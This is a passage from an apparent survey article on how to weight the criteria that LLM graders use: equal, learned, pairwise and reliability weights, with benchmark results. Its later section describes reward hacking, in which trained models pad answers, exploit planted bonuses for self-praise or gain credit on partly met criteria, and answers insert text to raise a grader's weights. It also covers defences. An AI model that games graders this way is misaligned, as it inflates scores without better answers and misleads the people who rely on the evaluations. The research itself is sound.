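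Qwen 3 8B comes fairly close to the second case. It had the highest repeat agreement on MT-Bench of the 17 graders that Norman and colleagues tested, but changing the order of the answers reversed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench. Its chance-corrected agreement with the correct answers there was 0.289, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) found a milder version of the same split, in which a DeepSeek model repeated its scores most closely but a GPT model's scores matched the official marks best.

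Inconsistent verdicts set a minimum on the number of errors. If the correct verdicts form a consistent ranking, then a grader whose 30 verdicts need at least four repairs must have made at least four mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts needed 4.08 repairs per question on the hard set, so it was wrong at least 13.6 percent of the time. But a grader whose verdicts need no repairs could still be wrong on every one, since a ranking in exactly the reverse order is also consistent.

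More consistent graders are often more accurate. Among Feng and colleagues' thirteen graders, the rank correlation between reversal rates and error rates on RewardBench 2 was 0.89. Brocai and Becker found a weaker correlation between overall consistency and accurate rankings, 0.56, which was not statistically significant in their 12 results. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they counted only pairs far apart in quality. A developer choosing a grader would therefore learn more from its reversals on these pairs than from its overall reversal rate.

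A grader can give consistent verdicts without following the rubric. The grader in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* kept most of its verdicts even when the researchers reversed a criterion's meaning, so keeping the criterion the same would have made the grader look more principled than it was. A rubric that the grader does follow can also make it consistently worse. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6 to 42.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

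## Fixed, learned and grader-chosen weights compared for accuracy

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so a good set of weights must also lead the grader to the better answer more often than other weights would. The simplest alternative is equal weighting, which psychologists found hard to beat long before language models existed.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed attempts to predict outcomes, such as students' later performance, from several measurements. Regression finds the weights that best fit the cases a researcher already has, but equal weights often predicted new cases nearly as well, and sometimes better. Howard Wainer had argued mathematically for the same conclusion in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976).

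This works only under certain conditions. The measurements need a common scale, and whoever adds them up must know which direction is good for each one. Equal weights compare best with fitted weights when there are few examples to learn from, because regression then fits accidents of the sample. They also do well when the measurements rise and fall together. Suppose K criteria have equally variable scores, every pair has the same correlation ρ, and the true weights are w_k. Equal weights then reproduce this share of the variation in the true totals:

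R² = (1/K + (1 − 1/K)ρ) / (Σ w_k² + (1 − Σ w_k²)ρ)

If the true weights are 50, 30 and 20 percent, equal weights explain 88 percent of the variance in the true score when the criteria are unrelated and 97 percent when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The share falls to 69 percent at a correlation of −0.3, which fits McClelland's warning about candidates that lead on different criteria.

### The same marks under different weights

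Yang and colleagues tested weights for graders by keeping the criteria and the pass-or-fail marks the same and changing only the weights. Each item in their six benchmarks has a question, two answers and a label for the better one. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite marked the answers, and GPT-4.1 judged importance for the methods that needed a model to do so. A method earned one point for giving the better answer a higher total and half a point for a tie. These are the percentages of available points:

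| Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, chat | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 | 73.02 |
| Numbers the model states directly | 77.8 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 | 73.22 |
| Coarse importance levels | 78.2 | 60.4 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 74.52 |
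| Average of repeated statements | 78.0 | 60.1 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 74.53 |
| Less weight for overlapping criteria | 78.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 74.68 |
| Pairwise importance judgments | 79.5 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 75.65 |

Weights that GPT-4.1 generated directly beat equal weights by only 0.2 points on average, and did worse on two benchmarks. Coarse levels, following the "essential, important, optional" scheme of Gunjal and colleagues, gained 1.5 points. Averaging weights over repeated generations, as DeepResearch Bench does, gained the same amount. GPT-4.1's judgments of which criteria mattered were apparently useful, but a single set of exact numbers captured them poorly.

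The best results came from the pairwise method that Yang and colleagues developed, in which the model compares each pair of criteria in both orders and says only which matters more. The method enters a fixed ratio, such as 2, for each preference in a comparison matrix, and 1 for a tie. If the model ranks accuracy above clarity and both above completeness, the matrix and the resulting weights are:

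| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 49.3% |
| Clarity | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 31.1% |
| Completeness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 19.6% |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, which satisfies

λ w_i = Σ_j a_ij w_j

where a_ij is the entry for criterion i against criterion j, and λ is the largest number for which such weights exist. A criterion therefore gets a high weight by beating other criteria, especially ones with high weights themselves. For accuracy, the right-hand side is 49.3 + 2 × 31.1 + 2 × 19.6 = 150.7, which is about 3.05 times its own weight. The same multiple holds for the other two criteria, so λ is about 3.05.

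This technique and the consistency check both come from the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. If the ratios were perfectly consistent, λ would equal the number of criteria, K. The check divides (λ − K)/(K − 1) by its average for random matrices of the same size, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. The example scores about 0.05. The score is not zero because a ratio of 2 between accuracy and clarity, and another between clarity and completeness, would imply a ratio of 4 between accuracy and completeness. If completeness were chosen over accuracy instead, the three choices would form a cycle, the score would rise to 0.43, and all the weights would be equal.

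When the score exceeds a threshold, the model is shown its earlier choices and reasons and judges every pair again. The new matrix is kept only if it is more consistent. Without this step, average accuracy was 74.9 percent. When the model compared all the pairs in a single request, the average was 73.95 percent, less than a point above equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging one pair at a time.

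### How much the weights gained

The average gain of 2.6 points is modest, and some of it may come from breaking ties. With pass-or-fail marks and equal weights, two answers tie whenever they pass the same number of criteria. If a fifth of the pairs tie, weights that broke all those ties and got 63 percent of them right would gain 0.2 × (63 − 50) = 2.6 points without changing any other verdict. That would still be an improvement, but a developer might get it more simply by keeping equal weights and having the grader choose a winner only when the totals match.

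Yang and colleagues also selected the fixed ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which tends to inflate a method's results. The choice of ratio doesn't explain the whole lead, because every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat the strongest competing method on average over four benchmarks. A test with both settings fixed in advance would give a fairer estimate.

The gains recurred with other models. With five models as markers on all six benchmarks, the pairwise weights scored higher than equal weights in 29 of the 30 combinations. With five different models judging importance, they scored higher in all 30. But the choice of marker sometimes mattered far more than the weights. On JudgeBench, equal weights scored 58.9 percent with GPT-4.1-mini's marks and 80.2 percent with Gemini-3.5-Flash's. Switching to pairwise weights added 1.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini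 and 2.8 with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

The pairwise method also takes more computation. It needs K(K − 1) requests for K criteria, or 90 for a rubric of ten, and twice that if a second pass is needed. On the precise-instructions benchmark, GPT-4.1 used about 186,000 input tokens per item. A developer who grades many answers to one question has to make these requests only once, because all the answers share the weights.

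In a further test, Yang and colleagues used the totals as rewards to train three small models. The table shows scores on BiGGen Bench, which covers nine capabilities, and win rates on Arena-Hard after a correction for style:

| Model and test | Before training | Equal | Averaged repeats | Less weight for overlap | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, BiGGen | 59.2 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
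| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard | 27.6 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BiGGen | 69.0 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 72.3 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 75.2 |

The pairwise weights did best in five of the six rows, but equal weights produced a good part of the improvement in several of them. GPT-4.1 both judged importance during training and graded the trained models, so a model trained on its judgments may score higher with GPT-4.1 than it would with people. This could inflate the pairwise weights' lead over equal weights and, to a lesser extent, their lead over averaged repeats, which also relied on GPT-4.1's judgments of importance.

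Yang and colleagues removed any weights that came with the rubrics, so their results don't show whether experts' weights would have done better. They also set all the weights without looking at the two answers in each pair, so the results don't test weights chosen after seeing the answers. Their prompt for judging importance explicitly forbids guesses about the answers. The method for overlapping criteria does use marks on sample answers, but only to see which criteria pass and fail together. The closest evidence on weights chosen after seeing the answers is still the RM-R1 experiment, in which instructions to write criteria and weights together added 0.6 points on RewardBench.

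### When a model's weights help

The method for overlapping criteria comes from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, who compared three sets of weights on the same criteria:

| Grader and benchmark | Equal | Model-assigned | Adjusted for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
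| Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, PPE | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

On PPE, a set of 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers, the model's weights beat equal weights by 1.4 to 2.4 points, much more than the directly stated weights did in the other experiment. The gain may be larger because Shen and colleagues had already removed redundant criteria and split up broad ones, which may have made the list easier to weight.

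They also explain when such weights should help. Let μ_k measure how strongly criterion k tends to favour the better answer, and let V be the variance of the noise in the weighted total. Under their assumptions, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

exp(−(Σ w_k μ_k)² / 2V)

Putting more weight on an informative criterion increases the sum, which lowers this limit. Overlapping criteria raise V because they tend to be wrong on the same answers. Shen and colleagues argue that a model's weights help only if one criterion clearly dominates and the model can recognize it. The μ_k are unknown without labelled answers, so their method adjusts only for overlap, which they can estimate from marks on unlabelled answers.

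The adjustment is fairly mild. Suppose two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.9, the third is unrelated to them, and all three vary equally. Equal weights give the overlapping pair 67 percent of the total, and the adjustment reduces this to 59 percent. The reduction is the same whether the pair covers something essential or trivial.

The choice of criteria mattered much more than the weights. In the same experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 42.9 percent when it used simple rubrics it had written from the question alone. On balance those criteria favoured the wrong answers, which breaks Dawes's condition that the direction of each measurement is known. When GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading sample answers, its accuracy rose to 66.8 percent. This suggests that reading answers can teach a model what to look for, although this result concerns the choice of criteria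 rather than weights, and GPT-4o read sample answers rather than the two it was comparing.

### Weights learned from preferences

Graders often agree about the qualities of two answers and still choose different winners. *JudgeProfile* examined this with 21 graders and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Each grader chose an overall winner and, in separate requests, chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Each comparison was run with the answers in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million requests.

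The researchers excluded two graders whose attribute judgments depended heavily on the order of the answers. Among the other 19, pairs of graders that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9 percent of attributes, and pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent. With all 21 graders included, pairs that chose different winners agreed on 83.6 percent. In one example, eight graders preferred the first of two home-workout plans and eleven preferred the second. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable judgment found the first more insightful.

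Agreement was below average on some of the attributes that matter most. When graders chose different winners, they agreed 91.5 percent of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0 percent of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2 percent about which was more factually accurate. Random choices would agree half the time. Disagreement about the facts may explain many of the split verdicts. The analysis counts only attributes on which each grader gave the same judgment in both answer orders, which leaves out many uncertain judgments.

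A stricter comparison supports the idea that weights affect verdicts. The researchers selected cases in which two graders both gave clear judgments on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The graders still chose different winners in 14.5 percent of these cases. Random variation in the overall verdicts could explain some of these disagreements, but it would not explain the researchers' next finding, that each grader had stable priorities.

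The researchers used logistic regression to predict each grader's verdicts from its attribute judgments. The coefficients serve as effective weights and, unlike the weights in a rubric, can be negative. When the researchers fitted each half of the data separately, the two sets of weights matched closely, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 after a correction for the smaller samples. The average correlation between different graders' weights was only 0.609. It was 0.575 when every grader's verdicts were fitted to the same attribute judgments, so differences in those judgments do not explain the differences in weights. The researchers note that the weights describe how a grader behaves and need not match how it computes a verdict.

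The researchers then kept the attribute judgments but replaced each grader's own priorities with learned weights, fitted to three-quarters of the labelled pairs from each source. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and all 21 graders improved.

A large part of the gain came from RM-Bench, whose pairs differ so clearly in style that the learned weights could predict the labels almost perfectly for several graders. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points instead of 5.49. If every source counts equally in the averages, agreement on RM-Bench must have risen by nearly 30 points. Learned weights can evidently exploit a regularity in the labels that has little to do with quality, much as a grader could have exploited the formatting marker in RM-R1's training data.

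The experiment compares learned weights with each grader's overall verdict, not with equal weights. Equal weights would make little sense for these attributes because the same attribute can count for or against an answer, depending on the source. People or models preferred longer answers in one source, while longer answers tended to be worse in another. Each source also had its own learned weights, and using them on other sources could lower accuracy.

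The researchers compared reweighting with two other ways of adapting four of the graders. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, in this case by training a small set of added parameters on the preferred choices. Rubric prompting names six important attributes in the instructions and leaves the grader to apply them. The figures are percentages of agreement with the labels:

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
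|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per source | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
| Rubric prompt, six attributes | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
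| Reweighting, six attributes | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |

With 256 labels per source, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four graders. Reweighting has only 87 weights to learn, while fine-tuning must also learn from the same labels how to change the grader's perceptions. With all the labels, fine-tuning won on the three Qwen models, probably because it could also improve their perceptions or learn that an attribute matters more for some questions than for others.

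The rubric prompts raised accuracy but did not reliably move the graders' weights in the intended direction. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose by three points, but the match between its effective weights and the target weights fell from 58.89 to 54.20 out of 100. For all four graders, the original attribute judgments also predicted the verdicts less well after the prompt. A rubric can therefore make a grader more accurate for reasons other than a change in its weights, and a developer who needs particular weights should have code apply them.

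Reweighting also has drawbacks. Judging 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 requests per pair. Using six attributes takes only 12 and scored at most 1.35 points lower in the table, but choosing those six first required a fit to all the labels. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) also warns that models' scores tend to bunch in the middle of a scale, which makes regression weights less reliable. *JudgeProfile* avoids this by having graders compare two answers on each attribute.

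Learned weights can only be as good as the preferences they are fitted to. *SurveyLens* fitted separate weights for each academic discipline, using preferences from Gemini-3-Pro in place of experts, and then checked the resulting rubrics against the judgments of 30 experts. Without such a check, learned weights could simply reflect another model's preferences.

### A computed total or one overall judgment

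A developer can also let the grader weigh the criteria by asking it for one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this gave better training results than a fixed weighted sum. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They describe fixed sums as harder to tune and sometimes brittle.

This doesn't establish that the grader chose better weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* separates weighting, which scales each criterion's contribution, from aggregation, which determines how the contributions combine. The overall score can change both. It can also give partial credit that pass-or-fail marks can't express and, unlike a weighted sum, prevent easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes.

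In a smaller experiment with 3,500 training questions, removing the importance labels did not lower the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The model scored 37.2 percent with the full rubrics and 38.8 percent without the labels. The difference is too small to show that the labels were harmful, but there is no evidence here that they helped. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent, so the less important criteria contributed something.

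The rubrics themselves made a much larger difference. In another comparison on the same benchmark, training with a 1-to-10 score and no rubric gave 23.9 percent, while training with an overall score gave 35.9 percent with model-written rubrics and 34.8 percent with human-written ones. These results fit Dawes's view that choosing what to measure matters more than choosing exact weights.

### Importance and reliability

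Some recent methods give more weight to criteria that a grader can mark reliably. This is a different aim from reflecting what matters to the user, because an important criterion can be hard to mark.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* estimates reliability by wording the same marking request in six ways. A mark is probably stable if the criterion passes under all six wordings, and doubtful if it passes under four and fails under two. The method compares each vote with about 2,000 earlier marks for which the right result is known. Before scaling, the weight is roughly the share of those marks that were at least as far from the right result as the current vote is from unanimous. A unanimous mark therefore gets a weight of 1. If a fifth of the earlier marks were off by at least one wording in six, a five-to-one vote gets about 0.2. The weights are then scaled to sum to one.

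On five benchmarks, these weights beat equal weights by an average of 6.6 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, 4.5 with Qwen 3.8 Max and 3.2 with GLM 5.3. Some of the gain came from taking a majority vote over the six marks, which added 1.8 points with DeepSeek when the weights were kept equal.

Because the weights depend on how clearly an answer passes or fails, two answers to the same question can have different weights. Suppose both answers pass one criterion and fail another. Every mark is unanimous and has a weight of 1, except the second answer's failure, which has a weight of 0.2. The first answer then scores 1/2 = 0.5 and the second 1/1.2 = 0.83. This is reasonable if a doubtful failure is nearly a pass. In that case, the weights serve partly as finer scores for each criterion, and they can break ties that pass-or-fail marks leave.

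One of the paper's examples shows why reliability can't replace importance when weighting criteria. An anxious user wants help with a job interview and gets two answers, one warm and practical, the other curt. The grader wrongly credits the curt answer with empathy, so it wins by four criteria to three. Ignoring the empathy criterion would only produce a tie at three each. The warm answer wins only if the grader marks empathy correctly, and empathy may be what this user needs most.

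Good weights improve accuracy only slightly when the rubric is poor. On RubricBench, Qwen 3.8 Max with equal weights scored 79.1 percent using rubrics that people had checked and 53.8 percent using model-written ones. The reliability weights raised the second score to only 55.1 percent.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, keep importance and reliability separate. Their training method starts with importance weights and drops criteria whose marks are too unstable. For each question, the grader marks 16 answers five times on every criterion. If φ is the correlation between two marks of the same answer, the reliability of an average of n marks is

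nφ / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

With five marks, a correlation of 0.2 gives a reliability of 0.56, so slightly more than half the variation in the averages reflects stable differences between answers. A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.36. The method keeps a criterion only if there is sufficient confidence that its reliability is at least one half. The importance weights of the remaining criteria stay in the same proportions.

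Dropping criteria that the grader marks erratically raised the average score on five tests from 30.6 to 33.7 percent for a small Qwen model and from 43.9 to 47.5 percent for a larger one, compared with a version that averaged the same number of marks but kept every criterion. Developers can protect criteria that must stay in the rubric on principle, such as a rule about emergency care, even if the grader marks them erratically. The method restores every criterion for the final evaluation.

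Stable marks can be wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the grader always choose its most probable next word, its marks became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15 percent compared with its most careful reasoning setting. Repeated marking can show that a grader is uncertain, but detecting a stable mistake requires labelled examples.

With such examples, a developer can combine importance and reliability without confusing them. If an answer is equally likely to pass or fail a criterion and the grader marks it correctly with probability p, the mark changes the expected score by 2p − 1, so the developer can multiply the criterion's importance by that amount. If accuracy has an importance of 0.6 and the grader marks it correctly 70 percent of the time, its discounted weight is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Formatting, with an importance of 0.1 and marks that are 99 percent correct,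 gets 0.098. The ratio between the two weights falls from 6 to about 2.4. Recording importance and reliability separately shows that accuracy lost weight because of the grader's errors, and that improving the grader would help more here than changing the priorities.

### What each arrangement needs and gains

The gains below come from different graders and benchmarks, so they do not form a ranking.

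| Arrangement | What it needs | Measured gain | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Criteria that point in the right direction | None; this is the usual baseline | How well it does with a better way of breaking ties |
| Experts' weights | Experts' time for each rubric | No figure from these comparisons | Whether they beat equal or model-written weights on the same marks |
| Learned weights | Labelled preferences, with most of the benefit from 128 to 256 per source in the sources tested | 5.5 points over graders' own verdicts; 4.0 without RM-Bench | Comparison with equal weights, and use on new sources |
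| Numbers a model states | A model that can judge importance | 0.2 points over equal weights in one experiment, 1.4 to 2.4 in another | Why the two experiments differ |
| Coarse levels or averaged repeats | A few labels, or several requests per question | 1.5 points over equal weights | Whether combining the two helps further |
| Pairwise importance | K(K − 1) requests per question, or more | 2.6 points over equal weights | Results with settings fixed in advance |
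| Less weight for overlap | Marks on sample answers | 1.7 points over equal weights in one experiment, 2.5 to 3.7 in another | Combination with importance weights |
| One overall judgment | A grader that reads the whole rubric | Stronger training results than a fixed sum | How much of the gain comes from the weights |
| Reliability weights | Repeated marks and about 2,000 labelled ones | 3.2 to 6.6 points over equal weights | Combination with importance weights |
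| Sighted weights | The answers, before the grader sets the weights | 0.6 points for criteria and weights together in RM-R1 | Comparison with blind weights on the same marks |

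## Who can manipulate the weights under each arrangement

Most accuracy tests use answers whose authors had nothing to gain from the score. Once a score determines which product a company buys or how a model behaves after training, someone has a reason to raise it. Manipulation here means raising a score without improving the answer. It can be unintentional, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. Four parties can manipulate a score: the author of an answer, a model trained on the scores, a grader that favours its own work or that of related models, and the designer of the rubric.

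### The author of an answer

An author who knows the weights can focus on the criteria that count most. This is often harmless. A student who learns that accuracy is half the grade and then checks every fact writes a better essay. It becomes manipulation when the author meets a criterion without providing the quality it is meant to measure, for instance by adding a stock warning to pass "mentions the risks".

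Blind weighting makes the weights harder to look up, but it doesn't keep them secret. An author with access to the same grading model can run it on the question and get a fair idea of the weights in advance.

Sighted weighting is the only arrangement in which the text of an answer can influence the weights. Suppose an answer opens by explaining that a beginner needs clarity above all. That gives the grader a reason to raise the weight of clarity, which helps the answer if it is clear but inaccurate. In a close contest, moving less than five percentage points of weight can change the winner. A developer can't simply forbid passages like this opening, because they may also be true and useful to the reader.

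If the weights are set without seeing the answer and code computes the total, the grader can't adjust the weights to fit the answer. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a model writes the criteria and weights from the question alone, but a grader then gives one overall score, so the grader can still depart from those weights after reading the answer.

How well the route works in practice is unknown. The closest studies measure scores, rankings and verdicts, and none edits an answer and records whether the grader's stated weights change. Researchers could test this by adapting the label-swapping experiment on stated weights so that one answer gets an added sentence on why clarity matters, instead of a label.

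An author may not need to change the weights if style already affects the criterion scores. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers and used a model to write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, making the idea sound grander or more certain. Others kept the persuasive style but removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw. Four general-purpose graders scored a plain, sound version above a persuasive, weak one in only 55.4 percent of pairs.

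That average covers results from 1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 94 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, both without background literature. Ties count as failures, so a grader that gives most ideas the same score does badly on this measure even if it does not prefer style. More information did not reliably help. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the sound idea in 75 percent of pairs when given only the text, and in 42 percent when also given abstracts of related papers.

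Instructing the grader to allow for style raised the average to 57.1 percent. A separate model, trained to identify each text's style and warn the grader about it, raised the average to 89.9 percent. Clarity was the most sensitive to style of the five criteria, so a grader free to give it more weight could increase the effect of style on the overall score.

### A model trained on the scores

A human author might try a few versions of an answer. A model in reinforcement learning produces many thousands, and the rewards reveal which criteria are cheap to satisfy even if the model never sees the weights. Take a medical question with this rubric:

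| Criterion | Raw weight | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | 4 | pass | pass |
| Five pieces of general advice | 1 each | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Contains no false statement | 1 | pass | fail |
| Total | 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 |

The padded answer gets four extra points for general advice and loses one for a false statement in the padding. Training on these scores makes both padding and the errors in it more frequent.

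Real rubrics have the same imbalance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or whether the answer avoids something carried 8.6 percent. Designers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

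They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rubrics and had three stronger models compare its answers with those of the original model. In the medical run with the more accurate of two training graders, the stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when judging with the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Accurate marking did not prevent the failure, so it came mainly from what the rubric left out.

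The model can also exploit inaccurate marking. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria the model had newly learned to pass, by weight, was rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent during the medical run. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part requirement when the answer met only one part.

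These runs can't show exactly which weakness the model exploited, because an ordinary grader has many at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted one weakness at a time by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the normal score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. A small Qwen model came to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature had appeared alongside good answers early in training. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

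A model can learn to exploit a fixed rubric, so one defence is to change the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a random part of each rubric at every training step, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question. In their medical run with no criteria hidden, a stronger grader's scores on a separate test peaked at step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's scores kept rising. Hiding about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science.

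Near-duplicate criteria weaken the defence. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5 percent of the time. Hiding them as a block raises this to 50 percent, which improved the results further.

The same researchers tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. The answers therefore influence the weights, but through a formula and not through a grader's judgment. *RuACT* (2026) gives a simplified version that multiplies each weight by

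1 + 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of answers that pass the criterion. The multiplier is 1.5 when half the answers pass and 1 when all or none do, so the answers can raise a raw weight by at most half.

In the medical test, POW3R scored 27.0 percent, below the 28.2 percent for no intervention. Criteria that divide the answers may be the ones the model is learning to exploit, and giving them more weight would then speed that up. But *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found POW3R about 0.9 points better than plain training on its own tests, so the effect seems to depend on the setting.

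### Letting the grader raise the weights of faults

In the padding example, the penalty for the false statement is too small. If the weight of "contains no false statement" is w, the concise answer scores (5 + w)/(9 + w) and the padded one scores 9/(9 + w). The concise answer scores higher once w exceeds the 4 points that the padded answer gained from its extra advice.

A designer could set the weight w to 5 in advance, but a fixed weight suits some errors better than others. A wrong date in a history of aspirin does little harm, while a wrong maximum dose could kill someone. Only a grader that has read the answer knows which kind of error the answer contains. This is a good argument for letting the grader choose the weight, and in particular for sighted weighting, where it chooses after reading the answer.

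In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions under several reward schemes and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results. In the table, coverage is the share of rubric weight that the answers satisfied, and precision is roughly the share of their sentences that were both necessary and correct. Wins are the share of comparisons in which the trained model beat the untrained one.

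| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins | Length, untrained = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Two general criteria added, on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Grader raises weights on what to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
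| Coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

With the standard reward, answers covered more of the rubric but grew nearly four times as long and lost almost half their precision. In one example, the model answered a question about coughing, signed off, and then started answering it again several times.

In the variant with raised weights, the grader's prompt includes the question, the answer and the listed weights. The grader marks each criterion, decides whether it requires or forbids something, and gives each forbidding criterion a new weight. That weight should be large enough that a violation lowers the score by at least as much as added content could raise it. It may never be lower than the listed weight, and the weights of the other criteria don't change. The grader also may not raise a weight because of the answer's own statements about what it avoids, a rule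 meant to guard against manipulation by the answer.

The floor prevents the grader from giving a fault less weight than the designer did, however persuasive the answer is. In the example, w can't fall below 1, so the padded answer can't score more than 9/10. But the prompt sets no upper limit, and with w at 100 the same answer scores 9/109, or 0.08. The floor also protects less when a rubric forbids several things. Suppose the padded answer obeys a second prohibition with a listed weight of 1, which brings its score to 10/11, or 0.91. If the grader raises only that weight to 9, the score rises to 18/19, or 0.95, although the answer still contains a false statement. A cap on each weight would limit both effects.

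Letting the grader choose the weights achieved little here. The win rate rose from 3.1 to 8.5 percent, but precision fell slightly, and on HealthBench the variant won 6.3 percent of comparisons, compared with 7.1 percent for the standard reward. One likely reason is that a heavier weight can only strengthen an existing criterion. If nothing in the rubric forbids repetition, changing the weights won't penalize it. The grader also set weights separately for each answer, so it may have judged two answers to the same question by different standards.

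The most successful reward changed what the grader measured. It combines coverage R and precision P as

2PR / (P + R)

so neither can make up for a very low value of the other. An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.25 gets 0.39, while one with 0.7 and 0.6 gets 0.65. To find unnecessary sentences, the method gives each satisfied criterion one credit and divides it among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. The grader then reads the answer and chooses how much credit a sentence needs to count as necessary, so this method leaves it some discretion too.

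The win rates come from GPT-5.4, not from doctors, and they depend on its prompt. With a different prompt, one precision-based variant's win rate rose from 44.0 to 84.6 percent. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses padding differently, by capping an answer's reward when its claims as a whole lack support.

### Tastes that come with the labels

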